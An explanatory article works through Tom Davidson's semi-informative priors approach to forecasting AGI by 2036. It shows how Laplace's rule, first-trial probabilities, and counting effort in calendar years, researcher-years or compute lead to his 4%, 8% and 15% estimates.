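# Calendar years, researcher-years or compute: how to count the effort spent trying to build AGI

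## What does it mean to count effort toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that could do the whole range of human mental work. Most accounts date the field of AI to 1956, when a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. Nobody has built it yet. Some forecasters treat that fact as evidence about when somebody will, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether they measure past effort in calendar years, the work researchers did, or the computation available to them.

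The most detailed attempt to estimate a probability from the failure to build AGI so far is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs able to match any human at virtually every cognitive task, at no greater cost than paying a human to do it. A collection of narrower programs would qualify if together they had all these abilities. A system that matched every accountant and chemist at a hundred times their wages would not count as AGI because it would cost too much.

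To keep opinions about particular machines out of the forecast, Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person learns how much effort went into AI, measured in researchers and computation, and that AGI has not arrived. They hear nothing else about the field. The probability they should give to AGI arriving by some later year is an outside-view prior, a probability set from general facts before looking at what AI systems can do.

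The isolated person can still know that scientific research has often reached ambitious goals, that most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and that AGI would have very large effects on society. They cannot use the achievements of AI programs, guesses at what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come, estimates of the computation AGI will need, or AI researchers' own predictions of when it will arrive. Reasoning from this excluded evidence is called the inside view. As Open Philanthropy explains in a shorter companion post, a forecaster taking the inside view maps out the steps to AGI and estimates how long they will take.

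The prior excludes facts that many people regard as the best evidence there is. Davidson accepts this, and offers the prior as a starting point to adjust using the other evidence. In 2021 he thought that evidence lowered the odds of AGI in the next few years, because the AI systems of the day fell well short of people in many kinds of work. Anyone who uses the prior now has to make that judgement again for current systems.

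### Learning from failure

The mathematics goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. Without the imaginary days, the share would be 1 after a single sunrise, making the next one certain.

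The same reasoning applies to AGI if each unit of effort counts as a trial and the arrival of AGI counts as success. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success. A run of failures does not change that chance, but it makes higher values less plausible, so the observer's estimate falls. If each year since 1956 is a trial, 64 had failed by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/66 for AGI in 2021 and about 20% for AGI by the end of 2036, the year Davidson focuses on.

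Davidson keeps this structure, including the one virtual success, but lets the number of virtual failures, β, take any size. The first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the first trial, is then 1/(β + 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which β is 1 and the first-trial probability is 1/2. Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which makes β 299.

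Suppose now that n real trials have failed. The record holds one success and β + n failures, so the chance that the next trial fails is (β + n)/(β + n + 1). If it does fail, the record grows by one failure, and the chance that the following trial fails is (β + n + 1)/(β + n + 2). The chance that k trials in a row all fail is the product of k such fractions. Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (β + n)/(β + n + k). The chance of success somewhere in the next k trials is therefore

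k / (β + n + k).

Virtual and real failures enter this formula only as a sum, so someone who began with 299 virtual failures and then saw 64 real ones should make the same forecasts as someone who began with 363 and has seen no real ones.

### The calendar-year forecast

If each calendar year is a trial and the forecast starts at the end of 2020, β is 299, n is 64, and k is 16, the number of years to the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

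If the first-trial probability is 1/2, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects hardly ever finish so quickly. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort, which Davidson considers a conservative estimate of how often serious scientific fields achieve their goals.

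Davidson arrives at his first-trial probability by comparing AGI with several classes of past events. Eleven large scientific and technological achievements took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes leaves out the failures. If the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions are the only two developments as transformative as AGI would be, their rarity suggests a probability below about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures are proved at a rate of roughly 1 in 170 per year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem much resembles building AGI. He calls these arguments fairly weak and would accept anything from 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts his forecast for AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, rightly points out that the whole framework depends heavily on this one subjective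 number.

The 64 years without AGI lower the forecast by less than one percentage point. If the isolated person had started counting at the end of 2020, with no failed years, the formula would give 16/315, or 5.1%. Under Laplace's rule the same 64 failures cut the forecast from 94% to 20%, because an observer who expected quick success revises their forecast much more when it doesn't come. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% on outside-view grounds must therefore have thought AGI extremely hard from the beginning, since the record of failure isn't enough to justify so low a number. Even when Davidson uses half a virtual success, which doubles the weight of each failure, the forecast drops only to 3.6%.

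One objection is that the chance of success cannot have been the same every year, since AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957, when much still had to come first, than in 1970. Davidson tests this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each of which follows the rule above. He keeps the probability of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the model shifts probability from early years to later ones. The forecast would fall if the isolated person knew that several achievements were still outstanding, but the exercise excludes facts about the state of AI.

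The observer must also choose a start date, the year from which to count failures. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson advises starting when the chance of the event becomes markedly higher than before. For a building's collapse, for example, the count would start when the building was built. For AGI the natural date is 1956, but he also considers 2000, roughly when a machine with computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. His results for AGI by the end of 2036 follow.

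| Start date | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Davidson does not trust the bottom row because the count from 5000 BC treats a year in the Bronze Age as a trial equal to a year in the 1990s, although technology advances far faster now. He weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, scaled so that the average year since 1956 counts as one trial. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast with a first-trial probability of 1/300 rises back to about 3%. The correction is sensible, but it implies that a year is only a stand-in for what people accomplish in it, which presumably holds for the years after 1956 too.

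### Three units of effort

Some changes of unit should not affect a forecast. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, though they differ only in how finely they divide the same period. Sevilla and Erdil propose a version of Laplace’s rule that gives the same answer for every division of time, but they warn that it performs poorly where there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there is with AGI.

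In Davidson's framework, the difficulty disappears once the first-trial probability shrinks with the length of the trial. If months replace years, 299 virtual failures become 3,588, the 64 failed years become 768 failed months, and the 16 years ahead become 192 months. Every number in the formula is twelve times larger, so the forecast is still 4.2%.

No single factor converts calendar years into researcher-years, because the number of researchers has changed. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019 and, for a rough comparison, supposes that ten people worked on AI in 1956. On those figures, more than two thousand times as much labour went into AI research in 2019 as in 1956. The amount of computation a dollar could buy grew far more, by a factor of about a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020.

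The period from 2021 to 2036 is a quarter as long as the period from 1957 to 2020. But if the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year throughout, which is Davidson's central assumption, the later period contains about 4.3 times as much research labour. The years to 2020 would then make up about a fifth of the total effort by 2036 for someone who thinks that labour produces AGI, but four-fifths for someone who thinks that research takes the same time however many people join in.

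Davidson measures effort in calendar years, researcher-years and compute. A researcher-year is one person's research work for one year. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer carries out, and Davidson tracks the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute record, as one trial because he is unsure even to within a factor of ten how much effort AGI will take. His central forecast for the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

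The choice of unit determines how much each year counts. AI research in 2026 uses far more people and chips than it did in 1960, and a forecaster who applies the rule has to decide whether that makes 2026 count for more. If the unit is calendar years, 1960 and 2026 are each one failed trial, and the person in isolation can ignore every figure in the annual message because the date alone fixes n and k. If the unit is researcher-years or compute, the date is not used in the calculation, and the forecast depends on how fast those figures grow.

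## Why count percentage increases instead of single researcher-years?

A forecaster who knows how many people worked on AI last year has to convert that figure into trials before using the formula k/(β + n + k). Davidson counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, rejecting the more obvious method of counting each researcher-year as one trial, as each calendar year was before.

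He compares three definitions. Suppose a field has 100 researchers in its first year and their number grows by 11% a year.

| What counts as one trial | Trials in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 51 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 100 | 111 | about 18,500 | accelerates |
| A 1% increase in the number of researchers within a year | 463 | 473 | 987 | rises linearly |
| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | stays constant |

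In the middle row, each year's count is the number of 1% increases needed to grow from one researcher to that year's workforce. A workforce of 100 takes 463 increases, and a year of 11% growth adds about ten and a half. Each definition needs its own first-trial probability, so the numbers can be compared over time within a row but not between rows.

The definitions treat diminishing returns differently. If every researcher-year is a trial, the ten-thousandth person to join the field adds as much to the chance of AGI as the tenth did. If 1% increases are counted within each year, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but the count starts over every January. If they are counted in the running total of researcher-years, each researcher adds less both as more people work in a given year and as past work accumulates. This last method also treats a thousand people working for one year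 as equal to a hundred working for ten, so it leaves out any benefit of spreading research over time.

A percentage count cannot start from zero, because the first researcher-year would then be an infinite increase. Davidson assumes that by 1956 the total was already growing at the same steady rate as the workforce, which implies that some research was done before then. With ten researchers and 11% growth, the implied total is about a hundred researcher-years. The assumption also keeps the bottom row of the table constant. If hiring suddenly speeds up, the total grows more slowly than the workforce for some years before its growth rate catches up.

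### From researchers to technology

Davidson's reason for preferring the running total comes from a standard equation in the economics of research, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is below 0, earlier discoveries have used up the easy ideas. At φ = 0, a researcher adds the same amount to A in any year.

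Davidson assumes that φ is below 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes the left side the growth rate of technology. If φ = 1, the right side is δ · L, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. But in many fields the number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while growth rates stayed roughly constant. If φ is below 1, a rising A holds the growth rate down, so it can stay constant even as the number of researchers grows.

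The rest is a short piece of calculus. Dividing the original equation by A^φ gives

A^(−φ) · dA/dt = δ · L.

Now add up both sides over all time until the present. Adding up L gives R, the total number of researcher-years so far. Since φ is below 1 and technology started from almost nothing, the left side adds up to A^(1−φ)/(1−φ), so that

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) · δ · R.

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−φ) leaves

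A = k · R^m, with m = 1/(1−φ) and k = [(1−φ)δ]^m.

Technology is therefore a power of total research, so a given percentage increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage, whether the total goes from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 or from 100,000 to 101,000. If φ is 0.5, the exponent m is 2, and 1% more research multiplies A by 1.01², a rise of 2.01%. If φ is −1, m is 1/2, and the same 1% raises A by only about 0.5%.

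The argument also assumes that each 1% increase in A, the level of technology, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% increase in R produces m such increases in A, so it also has a constant chance of producing AGI. The forecaster doesn't need to know m, because the first-trial probability already describes a 1% increase in research. Any φ below 1 leads to the same way of counting.

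Davidson also doesn't need to assume that twice as many people working at the same time get twice as much done. He could replace L with L^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is lower the more they get in each other's way. He leaves λ at 1 because his forecast depends on how fast AI research grows compared with a typical field, and a lower λ slows both in the same proportion.

The economics supports φ below 1 far better than it supports the assumption about AGI. Davidson defends that assumption partly from his impression that each 1% rise in technology involves a similar amount of qualitative progress. Major discoveries did not obviously become more frequent as the scientific workforce grew, though he grants that this is debatable. He also says he does not know even roughly how much effort AGI will take, so he should not use a rule that in effect favors a narrow range of effort.

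### What goes wrong with single researcher-years

With one virtual success and no failures yet, the chance of success within the first k trials is k/(β + k). It is 25% when k = β/3, 50% when k = β, and 75% when k = 3β, so the middle half of the probability lies within a ninefold range of effort.

If each trial is a calendar year and β is 299, half of the probability falls between year 100 and year 897. If each trial is a researcher-year and the workforce grows by 11% a year, half of the probability falls within 21 years, centred on the date when total research equals β, because total research grows ninefold in that time. In a note to the edition that Open Philanthropy first published, Davidson writes that counting absolute amounts puts almost all the probability into one or two orders of magnitude of effort, and most of it into about twenty years. That is somewhat too strong for 11% growth,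 where the most probable single order of magnitude holds 52% of the probability and the most probable two hold 82%.

The spike is still far too sharp for someone who knows as little as the person in isolation. The annual messages give them no reason to think AGI is much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. The spike's position depends entirely on β, and misjudging β by a factor of ten moves it by 22 years.

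The other fault is that repeated failure eventually stops lowering the forecaster's confidence. In a field that grows by 11% a year, next year's research equals about 11% of everything done before. Once β is small beside the work already done, the chance of success next year therefore stays close to 0.11/1.11, or 9.9%, for as long as the growth continues. Davidson points out that after a thousand failed years, or a million, the forecaster would be as confident about the next year as ever. Under the calendar-year rule with β at 299, a thousand failures lower the chance for the following year to 1 in 1,300. Counting 1% increases, whether within each year or in the running total, also makes confidence fall eventually.

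This problem appears long before a thousand years of 11% growth, which is unrealistic because it would multiply the workforce by about 10^45. When total research equals β, the chance of AGI in the next year is 5.2%. If the field then does another 2β of research and still fails, the chance rises to 7.6%. A forecaster who has watched researchers spend three times the expected effort without success should not become more hopeful about the coming year.

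### Can single researcher-years be defended?

Counting single researcher-years would be justified if φ were exactly 1 and equal percentage increases in technology had equal chances of yielding AGI. Each researcher-year would then raise technology by the same percentage, and so have the same chance of yielding AGI. But the argument fails if φ is even slightly lower. At φ = 0.99, m is 100 and 1% more research multiplies technology by 2.7, yet technology is still a power of total research, and the steady-state derivation still leads to the running total. Anyone who claims φ is exactly 1 also has to explain why a vastly larger scientific workforce did not produce vastly faster growth.

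The defender could instead assume that equal absolute gains in A, rather than equal percentage gains, are equally likely to be enough. Davidson treats this as another way to justify counting single researcher-years, but under his equation it works only if φ is 0, because otherwise researcher-years don't all add the same amount to A. At φ = 0.5, A grows with the square of total research, so the ten-thousandth researcher-year adds about ten times as much as the thousandth.

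Counting absolute gains in A has the same two faults whatever the value of φ, because A grows exponentially whenever research does. If research grows 11% a year and φ = 0.5, A grows 23% a year, the spike is sharper, and the chance of success next year settles at about 19%. At φ = −1, the spike is broader, and the chance settles at about 5% but still never falls.

Counting absolute gains also makes each successive 1% of progress more likely to produce AGI. When A, the level of AI technology, is a hundred times higher, a 1% rise is a hundred times larger in absolute terms and would have a hundred times the chance of producing AGI. Davidson finds this implausible, again because breakthroughs do not seem to have become more frequent. He admits that this is an impression, and the level of AI technology has no natural unit that could be used to check it.

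Another possible defence is to keep single researcher-years but use a smaller number of virtual successes. With a tenth of a virtual success, each further doubling of research has, in the long run, about a 7% chance of producing AGI, which spreads the probability widely and removes the spike. But the chance would stay at about 7% however many doublings failed. Davidson also rejects so small a number because failures would lower the estimate too sharply. If the first-trial probability were 1/100, fifty failures would cut the estimate to 1/600, although fifty failures at those odds would not be very surprising.

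### An argument without the research equation

One argument for counting percentage increases does not depend on φ. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) considers problems that take an unknown amount of effort to solve. He suggests that not knowing even the order of magnitude means giving no tenfold range more than about a 30% chance of containing the amount needed. The probability is then spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of effort within the plausible range has about the same prior chance of success.

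Davidson's test rules out counting single researcher-years because doing so puts 52% of the probability of AGI in one tenfold range of total research. Counting percentage increases in the running total spreads the probability more widely. With his central inputs, the first doubling of research has about a 6% chance of producing AGI, and no tenfold range holds more than about a sixth of the probability.

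Cotton-Barratt later extends the argument from one problem to a whole field. If the problems in a field vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are on average no more valuable than the easy ones, each doubling of effort brings roughly the same benefit. This holds whether researchers choose the best problems first or work on everything at once. In one of his examples, researchers divide their effort equally among 200 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the return on an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that the logarithmic rule predicts.

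He expects the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and when one discovery is worth far more than the others. AGI might well be such a discovery, in which case his argument about a single problem applies. That argument fails if the forecaster knows a slow but certain route to the goal, because the effort that route would take sets an upper limit on the difficulty.

Percentage counting can also give an awkwardly high chance that AGI arrives extremely late. The number of AI researchers cannot grow by 11% a year forever, and once it levels off, each year adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the total. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is 34% after 1,200 years of effort and 28% after 1.2 million. He presents such long tails as an answer to anyone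 who thinks his calendar-year forecasts give too little probability to very late dates. But 28% seems high for a project that most experts think is possible in principle, which makes the running total a better guide to the next few decades than to the distant future.

None of the three definitions uses the growth of the field as evidence about its success. People may be joining AI research because earlier research went well, in which case a fast-growing workforce is a sign of progress as well as a cause of it. Davidson mentions this omission as a drawback.

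### The same rule for compute

For compute, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the record amount used to develop a single AI system as one trial. A developer who uses ten times the previous record therefore adds 231 trials, while one who uses slightly less than the record adds none, however good the resulting system is.

The equation behind this has the same form as before:

dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ

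C, the record training compute so far, replaces total researcher-years, and its rate of increase replaces the number of researchers. The same steps give A = k · C^m, so if φ is below 1 and equal percentage gains in technology are equally likely to yield AGI, each 1% rise in the record has the same chance of yielding it. Epoch AI notes that the definition is based on the assumption that larger amounts of training compute are a key driver of progress. In this model, technology improves only when the record rises.

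The count again needs a starting point above zero. Davidson starts from the compute that one dollar would buy in 1956, assuming this was not enough for AGI. The amount is arbitrary, but starting at $100 would raise his forecast for 2036 by only about two percentage points.

He would rather have counted 1% increases in all the compute that AI researchers have ever used, which is the closer parallel to total researcher-years. He uses the record instead because total compute is harder to measure and forecast, and the record may be a reasonable proxy for it. Using the record also lets him examine the hypothesis that AGI will come from ever larger single systems. An earlier draft counted 1% falls in the price of compute, but he dropped that measure because it left out the growth in spending.

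If the largest system takes a steady share of all AI compute, the record for a single system and the total rise by the same percentage, so either gives the same number of trials. The two counts differ when developers use more of their compute for experiments, or for many systems of similar size. Total compute could then double without a new record, and Davidson's rule would count no trials.

Later forecasters still count percentage increases, but in a different quantity. In a pilot study of how AI might speed up its own development, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had over an earlier six years. Effective compute combines training compute with gains from better algorithms, so it can grow while the record for training compute does not change, if researchers find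 ways to get more out of the same compute.

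## How much does the choice of unit change the forecast?

A reader can reproduce Davidson's central forecasts for 2036 with the formula k/(β + n + k) and a few growth rates. The forecast rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years because AI research grows faster than other fields. Most of the further rise to 15% with compute comes from guesses about how much computation AGI needs and from starting the count later.

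### Researcher-years

The first-trial probability of 1/300 was an estimate for one calendar year, so it does not apply to a 1% increase in total research. Davidson converts it instead of making a new estimate from the number of researcher-years that other ambitious projects took. He arrived at 1/300 by comparing AI with other fields, and assumes it suits a field growing at a typical rate. For such a field, the forecast should be the same whether he counts years or research. A faster-growing field has more 1% increases each year, so its forecast should be higher if he counts research.

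He takes 4.3% a year as the typical rate, which is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At 4.3% a year, total research rises by 1% about 4.2 times a year, and at 11% it does so about 10.5 times. The ratio is the speed-up factor, s, the number of typical years of research growth that AI packs into one calendar year:

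s = ln(1 + actual growth) / ln(1 + typical growth) = ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) = 2.48.

The 299 virtual failures already stand for typical years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 count as 64s, or 159 typical years, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 count as 16s, or 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

16s / (299 + 64s + 16s) = 16s / (299 + 80s) = 39.7/497.3 = 8.0%.

Davidson's own table gives 7.9%. The sources he consulted suggested growth in AI research of anywhere from 3% to 21% a year, and the table below shows his results for that range. Its left-hand column gives the first-trial probability for a calendar year, before he converts it.

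| First-trial probability | Calendar years | Research grows 3% | 11% | 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 7.3% | 13% | 16% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

If AI research grew by 3% a year, s would be 0.70 and the forecast would fall below the calendar-year figure, because AI would be growing more slowly than a typical field. At 21% growth, s is 4.5 and the forecast is 11%.

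The typical rate is just as uncertain as the rate for AI, and it matters as much. The 4.3% figure is for American research as a whole, where large fields dominate the average. Davidson gives an example in which a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could together produce 4.3%, so the typical field would be growing almost twice as fast as the total. He also tries a rate of 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, which lowers s to 1.26 and the forecast to 5.1%. Ideally he would use the growth rates of the fields from which he derived the 1/300, but he doesn't have them. If those fields began small and grew quickly, as AI did, the forecast in researcher-years should be nearer to 5% than to 8%.

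### Why steady growth cannot push the forecast past 20%

Even if the number of AI researchers had doubled every year since 1956 and went on doubling until 2036, the forecast would be only 16%. Here s is 16.5, and the formula gives 263/(299 + 1,317). As s grows further, the 299 virtual failures become negligible and the forecast approaches 16/80, or 20%. It never exceeds 20% because steady growth multiplies the failures already seen and the trials still to come by the same factor. Laplace's rule gave 20% for a similar reason, since its single virtual failure is negligible beside 64 real ones.

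The limit explains why the table's columns differ most, proportionally, for sceptics. Counting researchers instead of years raises the forecast from 1.5% to 3.3% for someone who starts from 1/1000, but only from 12% to 16% for someone who starts from 1/50.

A forecaster who expects research to grow faster in future than it did in the past can get past 20%, but not by much. Davidson considers a field that grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% a year afterwards. It has fewer past failures than a field that always grew by 16%, but it also has fewer trials ahead, because total research takes years to catch up with a faster-growing workforce. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the two fields get almost the same forecast, 9.7%. The limit rises only from 20% to about 24%.

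A later start date has a much larger effect on the limit. If the count begins in 2000, only 20 years of failure remain. The formula becomes 16s/(299 + 36s), and the limit is 16/36, or 44%. Davidson's central forecast rises from 8% to 10%. His high forecast, which combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with 16% growth, rises from 15% to 25%. The calendar-year forecast rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because each failed year counts for less in that forecast.

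Using half a virtual success has the opposite effect, lowering the central researcher-year forecast from 7.9% to 5.8% and the high one from 15% to 8.8%. Davidson takes both possibilities seriously but judges that they roughly cancel, so he leaves his central figure at 8%.

### An exchange rate between research and compute

To carry the first-trial probability over to compute, Davidson defines X so that one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest amount of compute used for a single system.

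His estimate of X comes from OpenAI's analysis of progress on ImageNet, a widely used image recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total research roughly doubled in that period. One doubling of research would then have achieved as much as about 5.5 doublings of compute, and he uses 5 as his central value.

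Suppose the level of technology is A = R^a · C^b, where R is total research and C is the largest amount of compute. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^a, and X doublings of C multiply it by 2^(bX), so the two are equal when X = a/b. In a note to the edition that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson inverts this ratio, which must be a slip because it would make one doubling of compute worth five doublings of research. He also warns that if the equation has a different form, X depends on how much research and compute the field has already used, so it has no single value.

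An X of 5 may surprise anyone who thinks compute has driven recent progress, since it makes each doubling of compute worth little. Davidson answers that compute has been growing so fast that it can still drive a great deal of progress. But the estimate rests on one test of one ability, and it may no longer hold. He thinks it could be too low, because researchers also contribute in ways that the ImageNet figure misses, such as inventing new kinds of system. It could also be too high, because it credits the whole gain to researchers although they needed compute for their experiments. He calls it only a light anchor because the person in isolation is not supposed to know results like this at all.

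### The compute forecast

Over 299 typical years, growth of 4.3% a year increases total research by 5.47 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If X is 5, the same chance of AGI takes five times as many orders of magnitude of compute, so β is 27.3.

The failed trials run from a machine with one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Between the two, the price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude and spending rose by 6.7, so compute grew by 17.7 orders of magnitude without producing AGI. In one of his notes, Davidson puts the fall in price at 13.5 orders of magnitude instead, which would lower the forecasts by less than one percentage point.

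For the years to 2036 he assumes that the price falls by two more orders of magnitude, and he tries two levels of spending. A $100 million training run in 2036 would bring the total increase to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and a $100 billion run would bring it to 6.3. He thought $100 million conservative, because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018. He thought $100 billion plausible only if earlier systems had made money. The two forecasts are

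3.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 7% and 6.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3) = 12%.

The second table in the original is headed "$100 million", but its numbers are for $100 billion. Open Philanthropy's first edition has the same misprint.

The forecast for the cheaper run is lower than the 8% for researcher-years. In this scenario, the compute record rises by 0.21 orders of magnitude a year until 2036, compared with an average of 0.28 since 1956, so past failures count for more than they do when effort is measured in researcher-years. The forecast cannot exceed about 16% in this scenario, however small β is, while it can reach about 26% in the $100 billion scenario.

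The exchange rate between compute and research, X, matters about as much as the spending. If X is 1, a doubling of compute is worth as much as a doubling of research, and the forecasts are 13% for the cheaper run and 22% for the more expensive one. If X is 10, they are 4.4% and 8.1%, and the lower forecast is almost the same as the calendar-year one. A very sceptical forecaster who starts from 1/3000 gets 0.52% with calendar years but 8.1% with an X of 1 and $100 billion of spending. Davidson presents this as evidence that fast growth in compute can overcome even extreme initial scepticism. But with an X of 5, the same forecaster gets only 2.1%.

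He gets 9.5% by giving equal weight to the two levels of spending. With this method, changing the unit from researcher-years to compute adds less than two percentage points to the forecast.

### Anchors from biology

Davidson gets from 9.5% to 15% by including estimates of the computation that produced human intelligence. He admits that this departs from the spirit of his project, which excludes such estimates. He derives the first two amounts below from his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the brain's performance takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The third comes from another colleague, Ajeya Cotra.

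- Two weeks of brain activity come to about 10²¹ FLOP. He supposes that AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. AGI would then be impossible below this amount.
- Thirty years of brain activity, the computation with which a child grows into a capable adult, come to about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The computation in the nervous systems of animals over the whole course of evolution comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

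With the lifetime anchor, he keeps the start date at 1956 and assumes a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the time the compute record reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. Since the chance reaches 50% after β trials, β is about 18 orders of magnitude. He gets forecasts of 8.9% with the cheaper run and 16% with the more expensive one. GPT-3's training compute was already within a factor of about three of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the anchor implies that AGI had almost an even chance of arriving by 2020. The later forecasts are much lower than they would otherwise be because AGI had not arrived by then.

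With the evolution anchor, he starts the count at 10²¹ FLOP and assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹, which makes β 20. GPT-3 used about 300 times the starting amount, so only 2.5 orders of magnitude have failed. The forecasts are

3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13% and 6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 22%.

These forecasts are higher than the lifetime forecasts because of the late start date, even though evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much computation as a human lifetime. Starting the count at 10²¹ FLOP would raise the two original forecasts from 7% and 12% to about 10% and 18%, even with X still at 5.

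Davidson does not combine the late start date with the lifetime anchor. The gap between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ is only three orders of magnitude, and putting half the probability there would produce forecasts of 30% to 50% for 2036, which he considers unreasonably confident for such speculative premises. He also argues that the two premises conflict, since someone who thinks a lifetime's computation might be enough should allow that AGI could run on much less computation than a brain uses. Both points are fair, but the first rejects the combination partly because of the forecast it produces. The forecasts from biology therefore depend on which combinations a forecaster is willing to consider.

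### A log-uniform prior

A forecaster might think that AGI is very likely by the time anyone uses as much compute as evolution did. Davidson's usual method handles this kind of end point badly, because its distribution has a long tail. In one of his examples, AGI cannot arrive before 10²⁰ FLOP and has a 90% chance of arriving by 10⁴⁰ FLOP. To leave only 10% beyond the end point, the method has to put more than half the probability below 10²³ FLOP.

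For this case he uses a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability. He assigns 20% to the possibility that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP and spreads the other 80% over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹, so each gets 4%. By his count, developers had already passed 2.7 of these without building AGI. Redistributing that probability over the remaining possibilities raises each remaining order of magnitude to about 4.5%. The cheaper run covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a 15% chance of AGI. The more expensive run covers 6.3, which gives 28%, though his table lists 29%.

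Unlike the other methods, a log-uniform prior raises the chance of AGI in the next order of magnitude of effort each time one passes without it, because the same probability is spread over fewer remaining orders of magnitude. With virtual failures, the chance falls. The rise is sensible for someone who trusts the prior's end point, but the record of failures since 1956 doesn't support any particular end point.

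Davidson gives the four methods equal weight:

| Method | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform prior | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Equal weight on the two levels of spending then gives his 15%.

### The 2021 results together

The table below is his summary of all three units. The low column combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with cautious assumptions about growth, the high column combines 1/100 with aggressive assumptions, and the last column adds a late start date to the high case.

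| Unit of effort | Low | Central | High | High, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

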